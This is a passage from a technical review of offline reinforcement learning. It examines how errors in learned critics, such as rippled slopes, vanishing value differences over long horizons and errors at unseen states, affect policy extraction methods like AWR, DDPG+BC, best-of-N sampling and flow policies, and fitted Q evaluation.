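DDPG+BC avoids exponential weights and does not need V, but it depends on slopes that the critic's loss never checks. Keswani and colleagues show what this means for a version that minimises the squared distance to the logged action minus λ · Q. The best action for this loss lies at

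logged action + (λ/2) · slope of Q at the new action

If the slope never exceeds L, the action can therefore move by at most λL/2.

In the earlier example of a rippled critic, the estimate 10 − 6a + 0.1 · sin(200a) is always within 0.1 of the true value, 10 − 6a. At a = 0.314, however, its slope is +14 instead of −6. A gradient step of 0.02 times the slope moves the action to 0.594, which lowers the true value by 1.68. The correct slope would have moved it to 0.194 and raised the true value by 0.72. A ripple of 0.1 would hardly affect AWR or best-of-N sampling.

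Much smaller steps do less harm here because they move the action only to the top of the nearest ripple, 0.006 away. Small steps over a rippled critic mostly miss the chance to improve the policy. In general, if the critic's error is at most 0.1 at both the old and new actions, and its estimate rises, the true value can fall by at most 0.2. A slope error can do great damage only if the step jumps over the ripple or the critic's values are wrong farther away.

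Randomness in the policy can also smooth ripples. Averaging the example over Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the ripple's largest slope from 20 to 2.7, so the total slope always has the correct sign. Keswani and colleagues rely on such an average to prove that the variance of FOCAL's update grows only linearly with the variance of the critic's error. One term in their bound is divided by the square of the noise's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that term. The proof adds this noise to the actions, but the training loss evaluates Q at the network's output without it.

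The experimental results fit the theory but come from only two simulated tasks, an ant and a drone, with three training runs each. The experiment replaced FOCAL's slope-based terms with AWR and capped AWR's weights. The AWR version's safety cost varied more than the original's and exceeded the limit several times, while the original's stayed below it.

Slope-based rules also depend partly on the zero point. Cho and colleagues' version of TD3+BC divides Q by its average absolute value before combining it with the imitation term. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds 100 to every Q. If the average was 10, the critic's influence falls to one-eleventh of what it was, even though the bonus changes neither the slopes nor the best policy.

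Cho and colleagues try to detect untrustworthy slopes by comparing the slopes at the start and end of a proposed change in the action. Their score is the improvement that the first slope predicts, minus half the change in slope times the step length. Suppose the step is 0.1 and the first slope is 14. If the slope at the end is 12, the score is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3, but if it is −10, the score is 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2. The score sets the balance between imitation and the critic during training. Over the same 15 tasks, the subtraction raised the average from 79.4 to 83.0.

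Using the critic's own estimate of the improvement gave only 78.8. This is surprising, because the estimate should reveal a step that jumps over a ripple. Perhaps the critic also overestimates the value of the new action, so its values provide no independent check on its slopes.

### Distant goals make every difference small

In a *goal-conditioned* task, the agent receives a goal g as well as the state, and its value function estimates how well it can reach g. With a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, a state d steps away has the value

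V = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

and a state one step closer is worth γ^(d−1) more. At γ = 0.99 this gives:

| Steps to the goal | Value | Gain from being one step closer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.914 |
| 100 | −63.4 | 0.370 |
| 300 | −95.1 | 0.050 |
| 500 | −99.3 | 0.007 |

Beyond about 230 steps, an error of 0.1, only about 0.1% of the value, exceeds the gain from a step in the right direction. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the gain at 500 steps to 0.61, but the value there becomes −394, so a relative error of 0.2% still exceeds the gain.

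This loss of signal affects the extraction rules differently. If the true advantage is 0.007 and its error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated sign is correct only about 53% of the time, so a sign filter keeps and discards examples almost at random. AWR with α = 3 gives most examples weights between 0.74 and 1.35, so it stays close to plain imitation, which is safer but makes little use of the critic.

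Hierarchical methods split the decision between two policies. In *HIQL* (2023), a high-level policy chooses a compressed state as an intermediate subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that lead there. According to *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both levels in such methods rely on a goal-conditioned value function trained with bootstrapping and an expectile loss.

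The formula for V shows why splitting the decision helps. If the goal is 200 steps away and γ = 0.99, neighbouring states differ in value by 0.135. A high-level policy compares states 25 steps apart, whose values differ by 3.83, about 28 times as much. For a low-level policy whose subgoal is 25 steps away, one step in the right direction raises the value by 0.79.

At longer distances even the high-level differences vanish. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, moving 25 steps closer gains only 0.0012, while the value is almost −100. Errors can then put the states along a route in the wrong order, and a subgoal nearer the goal can have a negative advantage. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this value order inconsistency. Its method, OTA, trains the high-level value on sequences of n logged actions, called *options*. The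 target for a state is

r + γ · V(state after n actions)

where r is the reward at that later state. An ordinary n-step target would add up n rewards and multiply the later value by γ^n, which leaves the true values unchanged. OTA counts the whole sequence as one step, so it learns a different, compressed value. With n = 25, a goal 1,000 steps away is 40 steps away on the new scale. The value is about −33, and one option in the right direction gains 0.68, or 2% of it. Before the change the gain was about 0.001%.

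The OTA paper reports that these targets reduce the effect of noise and produce more consistent orderings in practice. But *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* notes that OTA uses the same option length for every state-goal pair. A length that suits a goal 1,000 steps away may be too coarse to rank states only 30 steps from the goal.

### Why did the most exposed rule do best?

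Park and colleagues found that DDPG+BC was the most reliable of three extraction rules, even though it uses slopes that are never checked in training. They trained critics with IQL, Sarsa or contrastive learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish states that follow an action from random ones. They extracted policies from them with AWR, DDPG+BC or best-of-N sampling, and varied the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs. The table gives some of the average scores.

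| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, Sarsa | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Half-cheetah, exploratory data, Sarsa | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large maze, varying goals, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze, one task, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Park and colleagues count DDPG+BC as at least as good as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. It scored higher in 13 of them. In another, all three rules scored zero, and on the hopper with IQL, DDPG+BC was one point behind, which they treat as a tie. AWR was clearly better only for the robot arm with IQL.

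The largest gains came from exploratory data, which contain many poor actions. AWR averages logged actions, so its choices stay within their convex hull. DDPG+BC can follow the slope of Q beyond the best logged action. When Park and colleagues plotted both policies' actions on the exploratory walker data, AWR's actions clustered near zero, while DDPG+BC's spread much further.

AWR also effectively learns from fewer examples than the dataset contains, because a transition with weight e¹⁰ counts as much as almost 3,000 transitions with weight e². On the smallest maze dataset, AWR with α = 3 overfitted severely. DDPG+BC weights all states equally and can improve the action even where the logged one was poor.

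The study's design limited how much damage wrong slopes could do. The researchers trained each critic without the policy, so the policy could exploit an error but could not feed it back into the critic's targets. They also tuned α for every combination of task and data size. In the maze with varying goals, DDPG+BC depended mostly on the policy's data when α was large, depended mostly on the critic's data when α was small, and benefited from both when α was 1. A user who can't test policies in the real environment might choose an α that makes the policy rely too heavily on a poor critic.

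Training a policy network may also average out some slope errors, because each update combines the slopes at many states to adjust one shared set of weights. If ripples at nearby states point in opposite directions, they largely cancel, while a consistent trend remains. This explanation fits the results, but Park and colleagues did not measure whether the critics' slopes were correct. Their scores show that the slopes contained useful information on these tasks, even if many individual slopes were wrong.

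### Slopes for policies that build actions in steps

Recent work uses *flow policies*, which turn random noise into an action in several small steps. They can represent several good but very different actions, whereas a simple Gaussian policy would spread its probability around their average. Training a flow policy with the critic's slope normally requires differentiating through all the steps, which is often unstable.

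Q-learning with adjoint matching (QAM) avoids this (Li and Levine, 2026). It takes the slope of Q at the finished action and carries it back through the steps of a separate policy that only imitates the data. This gives each step of the policy being trained its own target. Across 50 simulated tasks, QAM scored 44, compared with 8 for a flow policy with advantage weighting and 34 for a method with best-of-N sampling.

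QAM and the advantage-weighted method have the same ideal policy, the rescaled one from Dong, Lee and colleagues' bound. The 36-point gap therefore comes from how well each method reaches that policy, and using the critic's slope seems to help a great deal. A Gaussian policy that also used the slope scored 40, so a good result didn't require a flexible policy. However, the comparison doesn't completely isolate extraction, because QAM's critic bootstraps from the actions of the policy being trained, and a better policy can therefore also lead to a better critic.

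Li and Levine call the use of the slope a "double-edged sword" because a badly behaved critic can make training unstable, so they limit the size of each gradient. Dong, Lee and colleagues found this was not enough on a simulated task where a robot arm handles a can. QAM's training loss rose above 10²⁰, and its success rate fell from over 80% to almost zero. Training collapsed similarly with most of the settings they tried on this task and a lifting task.

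Their bound does not explain the collapse. It compares the ideal policies for two critics with similar values, but a loss of 10²⁰ means that training is far from an ideal policy. QAM also uses the critic's slopes, which a bound on value errors does not constrain. The slopes may have exploded because the critic and the policy reinforced each other's errors, or because the backward calculation magnified the slopes.

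The proposed remedy works without identifying the cause. It measures how far the fine-tuned policy's whole sequence of steps has moved from the original policy's, and strengthens the pull towards the original when that distance exceeds a fixed limit. Dong, Lee and colleagues report 68% success on 50 tasks, against 46% for the best alternative. The limit needs tuning because the best setting depends on the task.

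Another approach leaves the flow policy unchanged and applies the critic's slope only when the robot acts. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. The simplest takes the slope of Q at the half-finished, noisy action. The critic has never trained on such actions, and the results were poor. Yet this method's actions had the highest predicted Q of all the slope-based methods compared, so the critic's estimates hid the error.

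Slopes can mislead policy extraction even when the Q-function is exact. Zhou and colleagues also tested this in a one-dimensional example with three clusters of actions. Following the slopes at noisy actions led to the wrong final action at every strength they tried, because a change that improves a noisy action may not improve the action it becomes once the noise is removed.

The method, QGF, first predicts the finished action with one large step, then uses the slope of Q there to adjust the current small step. Calculating derivatives through all the remaining steps is more exact, but it gave directions that changed much more when the researchers added a little noise to the action. QGF outperformed best-of-4 sampling with far less computation, although best-of-16 did slightly better. QGF improved considerably when it used a critic from QAM instead of IQL, so better extraction still needs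 a good critic.

### Separating proposals from selection

Best-of-N sampling does not use the critic's slopes. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a flow policy only by imitation, then used a separately trained critic to choose among its proposed actions. With an IQL critic, the average success rate on 30 goal-conditioned tasks was 68.49%, compared with 47.89% for an actor trained with the critic's guidance.

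Separation helped less when the alternative already trained its actor on the slope of Q. The standard version of Transitive RL (TRL), which learns long-distance values by combining the values of shorter routes, trains its actor this way. It averaged about 51% across the same six environments, while imitation and selection with a transitive critic reached 57%. This smaller gain is consistent with Park and colleagues' results.

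Lin and colleagues also varied N. On a task with two cubes, the success rates were:

| Candidates | IQL critic | Transitive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 69% | 19% |
| 4 | 77% | 26% |
| 8 | 69% | 19% |
| 16 | 69% | 12% |
| 32 | 62% | 11% |

Choosing at random among 32 candidates gave a success rate of 7%, so the improvement came from the critic's ranking. Even a choice between two actions at every step turned an almost useless policy into a fairly good one.

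Too many candidates made the results worse. If all candidates are equally good and their Q-values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest Q-value is too high by 1.03 on average with N = 4 candidates and by 2.07 with N = 32. This does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but a larger sample is also more likely to include a strange action whose value the critic overestimates badly enough for it to be selected.

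Lin and colleagues argue that an actor trained with the critic's guidance drifts towards such actions. They marked out a region that should contain 95% of the imitation policy's actions. After training, 6.8% of that policy's actions fell outside it, compared with 16.8% for an actor trained on the slope of Q and 31.3% for one trained with advantage weights. The weighted actor's larger share need not contradict the rule that AWR stays within the convex hull of logged actions, because an action can be rare in the log and still lie inside the hull. AWR is designed to favour rare actions with high advantages, so part of this drift may improve the policy.

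Pessimism did not remove the conflict between staying near the data and choosing good actions. On the two-cube task, a CQL penalty strength of 2 gave the smallest share of unusual actions, but success peaked at a strength of 10. Selection is also limited to the actions that the imitation policy proposes.

### When the best-looking action depends on a tiny feature

A very small error can also reverse a choice when two actions look almost equally good but differ greatly in a way that the data do not reveal. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct such a case with a linear value function. Each action has two features, and its reward is

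w₁ · (first feature) + w₂ · (second feature)

The log shows that w₂ = 1 but contains no information about w₁, which may be +1 or −1. With a perturbation of 0.02, the features are as follows:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.99) | (−1, 1.01) |
| B | (1, 1.01) | (−1, 0.99) |

A naive policy ranks the actions by the only known weight, so it takes action 2 in state A and action 1 in state B. A change of 0.02 in one feature reverses its choice. If w₁ is +1, its action in state A earns only 0.01. Choosing at random would earn 1 on average whether w₁ is +1 or −1, because the w₁ terms cancel in the average.

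Golowich and Moitra obtain this protection by adding Gaussian noise to the weights before each choice. With a standard deviation of 0.14, the policy takes action 1 about 47% of the time in state A and 53% in state B, so the same small change in a feature shifts the probabilities by only 6 percentage points. AWR's probabilities would also change only slightly. With α = 3 and both actions equally common in the log, a difference of 0.02 in Q gives the preferred action a probability of about 51.5%. Best-of-N sampling would reverse its choice whenever both actions were among the candidates.

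Randomising loses reward when the visible difference is real, since the policy then sometimes takes an action it could have known was worse. Golowich and Moitra use this conflict to prove a limit for every offline algorithm in their setting. Let ε be the *inherent Bellman error*, which measures how badly linear functions can fail to represent the result of a Bellman update. Even with unlimited data, the loss of reward can be proportional to √ε, which is on the order of 0.01 for ε = 0.0001. An agent that can collect its own data can keep the loss proportional to ε. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm matches the √ε rate by using noise with a standard deviation of about √ε.

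The proof covers linear critics and the worst-case task, so it does not show how often a neural network would face such a choice. The comparison policy in the construction is also not optimal for the task. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether an offline algorithm could avoid the square root if the logged data covered the optimal policy well.

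## On states met only at deployment, does the value or the policy fail?

Most extraction rules train the policy only at logged states. At deployment, the agent's own actions may take it to a state outside the log, where neither the critic nor the policy was trained. The policy can fail there even if the critic was perfect at every logged state.

### How an agent leaves the data

Small action errors are enough to take a policy to unfamiliar states. Suppose a robot drifts 0.01 further from its intended path at every step, and its next action multiplies its existing deviation by some factor. Under a policy with a factor of 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, but with a factor of 1.05 it reaches 26 after 100 steps. Both policies make the same small error on the path, so a test at logged states could not distinguish them.

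In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such growth can occur even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. They consider smooth, deterministic policies learned only from an expert's data. For some of these systems, the lowest achievable error at deployment exceeds the lowest achievable error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The result applies to any algorithm that learns such a policy, so it covers offline reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

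The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the data. Each has its own expert, whose actions would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate neither expert, and a policy that does imitate an expert will destabilise one of the systems. In a simulation of such a system, zero or random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

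Levine and colleagues' bound for imitation grows only with the square of the task's length. Such bounds are based on counting mistakes, so they rely on the learner usually reproducing the expert's action exactly. With continuous actions, such as motor forces, a learned action is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's data spread widely enough around its path. More complex policies can help too, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time.

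Action errors, random dynamics and external disturbances can take an agent to states outside the data. The task may also start in such a state, as *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) points out.

Studies differ on how far agents stray from the data. Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, compared TD3+BC, CQL, IQL and COMBO. They measured unfamiliarity by the uncertainty of an ensemble of models trained to predict the robot's motion. For a half-cheetah with a mixture of medium and expert data, the median uncertainty was 11.0 in the logged data, 10.7 for TD3+BC and 9.2 for CQL, so the two agents were typically in familiar states. On the same dataset, Mao and colleagues found that both methods tended to reach states outside the data with extremely low true values. The findings are compatible because rare excursions barely affect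 a median, yet a single one can ruin an episode.

### Policy error on three sets of states

The second half of the 2024 study by Park and colleagues asks where the policy goes wrong. They measure the error as the average of

(π(s) − π\*(s))²

where π(s) is the policy's action and π\*(s) is an expert's action in the same state. They average it over three sets of states:

- *Training error:* states the policy trained on, from 95% of the logged trajectories
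- *Validation error:* states from the other 5%, which are new but of the same kind
- *Deployment error* (the paper calls it evaluation error): states the policy reaches when it acts by itself

The study used six simulated tasks. In two of them, a four-legged robot crosses a medium or a large maze. In another, a robot arm does kitchen jobs, and in the other three, a robot hand handles a pen, a hammer or a door. Expert policies already existed for the hand tasks. For the mazes and the kitchen, the researchers trained expert policies with additional online data until performance stopped improving. They trained the maze policies from arbitrary positions so that these would also act well away from the usual route.

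The researchers trained IQL offline for 500,000 or a million updates, then let the agent act in the environment and continue training, with one update per step, until it reached two million updates. The states an agent visits are the ideal data for improving its behaviour in those states, so the errors that fall during this phase should show where the offline agent had room to improve.

In many of the environments, the deployment error fell while the training and validation errors stayed flat. Deployment error also predicted reward better than the other two. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already learn about the best possible policy on the states the data cover, and that performance often depends mainly on how the policy generalises to the states it reaches when deployed. If so, much research on unfamiliar actions at familiar states addresses a problem that current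 methods have largely solved.

A smaller experiment in the same paper supports part of this more directly because it had no critic. The researchers trained a maze robot by plain imitation, using one of two descriptions of its position. One gave the raw x and y coordinates, and the other replaced each coordinate with 32 smooth step functions. Each description can be converted into the other, so they contain the same information. Training and validation errors were nearly identical, but deployment error and success differed greatly. A policy network can therefore fail on unfamiliar states even without a bad critic.

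### What the falling error leaves open

The measure penalises any difference from the expert's action, including harmless ones. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left, with action −1. Passing on the right, with action +1, is just as good but has an error of 4, while driving straight into the obstacle, with action 0, has an error of only 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their experts may not be optimal. They suggest comparing the true values of the actions instead, but report that deployment error correlated strongly with performance in practice.

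The deployment error also depends on where the policy goes. For example, a policy with an error of 0.1 on the main route and 4 elsewhere has a deployment error of 0.88 if it spends 20% of its time off the route. If further training corrects one bad turn and the time off the route drops to 5%, the error falls to about 0.30, even though the policy has not improved at any state off the route.

The experiment also cannot separate the policy's effect from the critic's. During the online phase, IQL's critic trains on real rewards from the newly visited states, and the policy trains on the improved values. A lower deployment error could therefore come from a better critic, a policy that has now trained on those states, or both.

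A training error can also be flat without being low. The study extracted its policies with AWR, which keeps imitating logged actions. In the kitchen environment it used α = 0.5, so an advantage of 1 raises an action's weight by only 65%. The error there could have stayed flat because AWR could not reduce it further, which would fit the paper's finding that AWR makes poor use of the critic.

Park and colleagues propose collecting data with wider coverage. They added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions in a maze task and the pen task, and trained IQL on the resulting data. Performance generally improved as coverage widened, even though the logged actions became worse. This agrees with the theorem about spread-out data, but wider coverage helps the critic as well as the policy.

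### Correcting the policy while it acts

If nobody can collect better data, the critic can still guide the policy at the states it visits. Park and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, both with a *frozen* critic, which no longer trains. *On-the-fly policy extraction* (OPEX) takes the policy's action and moves it up the critic's slope before the robot acts:

a ← a + β · (slope of Q with respect to a)

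*Test-time training* (TTT) changes the policy network itself. It continues training on a mixture of logged and newly visited states and maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) − β · KL(π_off, π)

where π_off is the original offline policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. In OPEX a larger β means a larger correction, but in TTT it means a stronger pull towards the original policy. TTT needs the visited states but not their rewards, because the critic supplies the training signal.

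The tests covered eight tasks involving mazes, kitchen jobs, and walking or running robots, with eight training runs per task. Both methods outperformed ordinary IQL and best-of-16 sampling on many of the tasks, often by significant margins. The researchers attribute this to better generalisation at deployment.

Some of the gain may come from better actions at familiar states rather than from generalisation to unfamiliar ones. OPEX corrects the action at every step and starts from an AWR policy, and Park and colleagues' extraction comparison had already shown that using the critic's slope usually works better than AWR. To isolate generalisation, a researcher could apply the correction only at states far from the data and measure how much of the gain remains.

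The step size, β, is also hard to choose without trying the policy in the environment. For OPEX, it was 0.0003 in the kitchen, 0.3 in the mazes and 1 for the robots with exploratory data. If someone selects β by the resulting reward, useless slopes lead to a tiny β and no gain, so the results seldom reveal a harmful slope.

Later work confirms that frozen critics can improve actions at deployment. Zhou and colleagues tested QGF, which uses the critic's slope to guide a flow policy while it is still building the action. On 20 manipulation tasks, QGF did significantly better than a method that, like OPEX, adjusts only the finished action. Correcting too strongly pushed actions away from the data and reduced QGF's performance.

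They also varied the quality of the critic and the policy separately. With a fixed policy, critics trained on half or a quarter of the data led to worse results on some tasks. With a fixed critic, policies trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. A good critic can therefore make up for a weak policy when it corrects every action, but the reverse is not always true. They did not report results for familiar and unfamiliar states separately, so the experiment does not show in which states the weaker critics failed.

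### A useful slope at a wrong value

OPEX and TTT both query the critic at states that may be missing from the log. Their gains are therefore evidence about the critic there, but only about its slope in the action. For a small step, the true value changes by about

β · ( g₁ĝ₁ + g₂ĝ₂ + … + gₙĝₙ )

where gᵢ is the true slope in action coordinate i and ĝᵢ is the critic's slope. The step helps if this sum is positive, in other words if the two directions are less than 90° apart. Suppose that the true value at an unseen state is −5 − (a − 0.8)², and the critic's estimate is 3 − 2(a − 0.6)². At a = 0.2 the true value is −5.36 and the estimate is +2.68. The estimate is wrong by 8 and has the wrong sign. Its slope is 1.6, so OPEX with β = 0.1 moves the action to 0.36, which raises the true value by 0.17. A safety filter that trusted the sign of the same estimate would let the robot continue.

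Adding any function of the state alone to Q leaves the OPEX step unchanged. Neither method uses V after the offline policy has been trained, so their gains cannot show whether the sign of Q − V is correct either. The slope of Q with respect to the action need not be right at every state for the step to help on average. If the step helps at 60% of states and hurts by the same amount at the other 40%, the average benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the slope were always right.

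Selecting among candidate actions requires even less of the values, because only their order matters. Lin and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of Q leaves the choice unchanged. For example, three actions valued at 1, 2 and 3 would lead to the same choice if their values were −300, −20 and −1.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a related result for unseen environments. In their example, a two-jointed arm must reach the centre of a circle. It trains with its shoulder at four points on the circle, 90° apart, and then has to work from any point on it. They train a very wide network on values that are deliberately too low. If the underestimates are the same at all four points, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, the greedy policy is optimal at the new points with high probability, however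 large the underestimates. Much smaller underestimates can guarantee failure in some tasks if they differ between the four points.

In experiments with ordinary networks, performance stayed close to optimal even when the symmetric underestimates were ten times the highest possible return. Errors of that size can turn positive values negative, so a policy can make good decisions on new states even when their estimated values have the wrong sign. The theory assumes that the new states are exact rotations of familiar ones and that the policy is already optimal in training. These conditions would rarely hold for a new building.

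Another method trusts the critic less on unfamiliar ground. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy with reinforcement learning and another by imitation, and choose between their actions at each step. They score the first policy's action with

median of the critics' estimates − f · (standard deviation of the estimates)

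where the penalty f is larger when the logged trajectories all earned similar returns. When the critics disagree strongly, the agent falls back on imitation. The combination can outperform both of its component policies and competes with leading methods on numerous benchmarks.

This penalty measures disagreement about values, which can differ from disagreement about slopes. Three critics that estimate 4, 10 and 16 may all have the same slope, which OPEX could use even though the penalty is large. Critics that all estimate 10 may have opposite slopes. The success of switching is therefore consistent with the success of OPEX, but neither method's score measures how often critics are right at unseen states.

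### Good agents with inaccurate critics

Fu and colleagues tested the critics' rankings directly on nine datasets from three simulated robots, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker. The four offline agents and a nearly optimal online agent collected test states, and the offline agents proposed actions in those states, with some added noise. Each offline critic then ranked all the proposed actions. The researchers compared its ranking with the one from the online agent's critic, which stood in for the true optimal values.

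A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. All the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.16. For each dataset, the table compares the highest-scoring agent with the agent whose critic had the highest correlation.

| Dataset | Highest score | Its correlation | Highest correlation | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | COMBO, 54.6 | 0.01 | TD3+BC, 0.13 | 48.9 |
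| Hopper, medium | COMBO, 92.2 | 0.05 | IQL, 0.11 | 64.6 |
| Walker, medium | TD3+BC, 84.4 | 0.02 | IQL, 0.08 | 80.3 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | COMBO, 52.2 | 0.02 | TD3+BC, 0.05 | 45.2 |
| Hopper, replay | COMBO, 96.5 | 0.14 | COMBO, 0.14 | 96.5 |
| Walker, replay | CQL, 77.7 | −0.04 | TD3+BC and IQL, 0.10 | 77.2 and 73.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | CQL, 90.9 | 0.08 | COMBO, 0.09 | 61.5 |
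| Hopper, medium and expert | CQL, 105.2 | 0.11 | COMBO, 0.16 | 77.6 |
| Walker, medium and expert | TD3+BC, 110.2 | 0.10 | IQL, 0.15 | 107.7 |

The best agent had the best-ranking critic on only one of the nine datasets. Fu and colleagues conclude that a better agent can have a less accurate critic.

Correlations this low probably understate the critics' accuracy, because the reference was also a learned critic. Suppose the true values of the proposed actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and both critics make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The critics then correlate at 0.1 with each other, but at about 0.32 with the true values. Many of the proposed actions may also have been almost equally good, so that small errors could easily change their order, but the order would often not matter.

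The study also compared the actions of five agents. On the half-cheetah's medium data, COMBO chose the best action 41% of the time and the worst 33% of the time, both more often than any other agent, yet it had the highest score. On the walker, where Fu and colleagues found that bad actions could end an episode early, COMBO scored only 62 on the replay data. Performance therefore depends on how much harm a wrong action does as well as how often the agent chooses one.

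On the hopper's medium data, COMBO scored highest even though its actions were the furthest from the expert's. This need not contradict Park and colleagues' finding that error predicts performance. They followed one method as it trained and measured the error on its own states, whereas Fu and colleagues compared different methods on a shared set of states.

In the most informative test, Fu and colleagues replaced AWR, IQL's extraction rule, with a loss that follows the critic's slope and also imitates the data. The total score over the nine datasets rose from 690 to 759, and scores improved on every dataset, though only slightly on some. IQL trains its critic without using the policy, so a better critic cannot explain the gain. Critics with very low measured rank correlations still had slopes that could improve a policy.

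Park and colleagues criticise the study for drawing its conclusions only from walking and running tasks, which they describe as relatively simple and saturated. They add that it did not vary the amount of data or identify policy generalisation as a bottleneck. These gaps limit how widely the extraction result applies, but Park and colleagues' own larger comparison supports it.

### When the critic is the weaker part

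Two later studies show that better policy generalisation would not solve every problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed goals that might require generalisation beyond the data and collected up to a billion transitions for each of four difficult robot tasks. Standard methods, including IQL, still performed far below the maximum, and all failed completely on a task with eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million parameters did not solve it either.

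To find out why, the researchers built a task in which the agent must choose correctly between two actions in hundreds or thousands of consecutive states. A wrong choice sends it back to the start. Each step gives a reward of −1, so with 512 states the value at the start is about −511, but a wrong first action adds only one step. The data covered every state and action evenly. They compared a critic that bootstraps after every step with one that bootstraps after 64 steps. Both matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

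If every bootstrapped target adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, 512 of them add up to 5.12, enough to hide a difference of 1. With 64-step targets there are only eight, which add up to 0.08. The critic therefore failed at familiar states because the task was long. The policy also mattered, since methods had no success on the eight-cube task unless they split the policy into one network that chose subgoals and another that pursued them.

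Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, blame the critic's generalisation. In a large maze, an ordinary network gave high values to states that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the far side of a wall. With the same training objective, they replaced only the critic's architecture with one that represents values as a kind of travel distance. This reduced the wrongly high values across walls and improved performance in the mazes, so the policy could not have been the only bottleneck there. The same architecture tended to reduce performance on manipulation tasks.

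Even if the robot has visited every part of such a maze, the critic may receive an unfamiliar input, because it takes a state and a goal together, and that pair may never have appeared on one logged route. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from the goal has a value of −39.5, but a critic that does not account for the wall might estimate −1. The critic's slope would also be wrong, with estimated value rising towards the wall, so a correction that follows it would push the robot into the wall.

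## Can value estimates be trusted to judge policies and to flag unsafe states?

A correction such as OPEX uses only the critic's slope, so it can help even where the value is badly wrong. People also use values directly, to decide which of several policies to deploy or when to stop a robot. An error in these values can change the decision even if every slope is right.

### Fitted Q evaluation

A hospital that has trained several treatment policies offline has to estimate their returns from the log before it can choose one. *Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) is a common method. For a given policy π, it works as follows:

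1. Start with any estimate of Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every logged transition, compute the target r + γ · Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action that π takes in s′.
3. Hold these targets fixed and fit a new Q to them by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles, then average Q(s,π(s)) over the starting states.

Policy evaluation keeps π fixed, so π cannot shift towards actions with overestimated values as it does in training. But π may still choose out-of-distribution actions in the next state s′, and the uncorrected value estimates for those actions then enter the targets.

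Errors can grow from round to round even if the log covers every state and the critic can represent the true values. Suppose state A always leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The critic has one weight, w, and estimates the values as w for A and 2w for B, which is correct when w = 0. If the log contains both transitions equally often and γ = 0.99, every target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. The weight that best fits both targets is 1.188w. An initial error therefore grows by 18.8% per round, and almost a thousandfold in 40 rounds.

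According to *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025), the cause is a mismatch between the log and the policy. Regression keeps the average error over the log small, but the Bellman update may not shrink that average. It does shrink a suitable average over the states and actions that the policy visits. The paper therefore weights each logged transition by how often the policy visits its state and action, divided by how often they appear in the log. A policy that starts in A spends one step there and the rest in B, so A gets 1% of its discounted visits and B gets 99%. With those weights, w shrinks by 0.75% per round.

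This remedy requires a log that contains everything the policy visits, and the weights must be estimated. Even with exact weights and unlimited data, the final error at γ = 0.99 can be about 200 times the smallest error that any critic of the chosen form could achieve. The proof also does not cover ordinary neural networks.

### How coverage enters the error

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove an error bound for FQE with a linear critic. For rewards between −1 and 1 and K rounds, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

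γ^(K/2) / (1−γ) + 4 · √C · ε / (1−γ)² + sampling error

C is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the log contains it. As in Golowich and Moitra's result, ε is the inherent Bellman error, here averaged over the log. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of transitions and grows when the policy's features vary in directions in which the logged features hardly vary.

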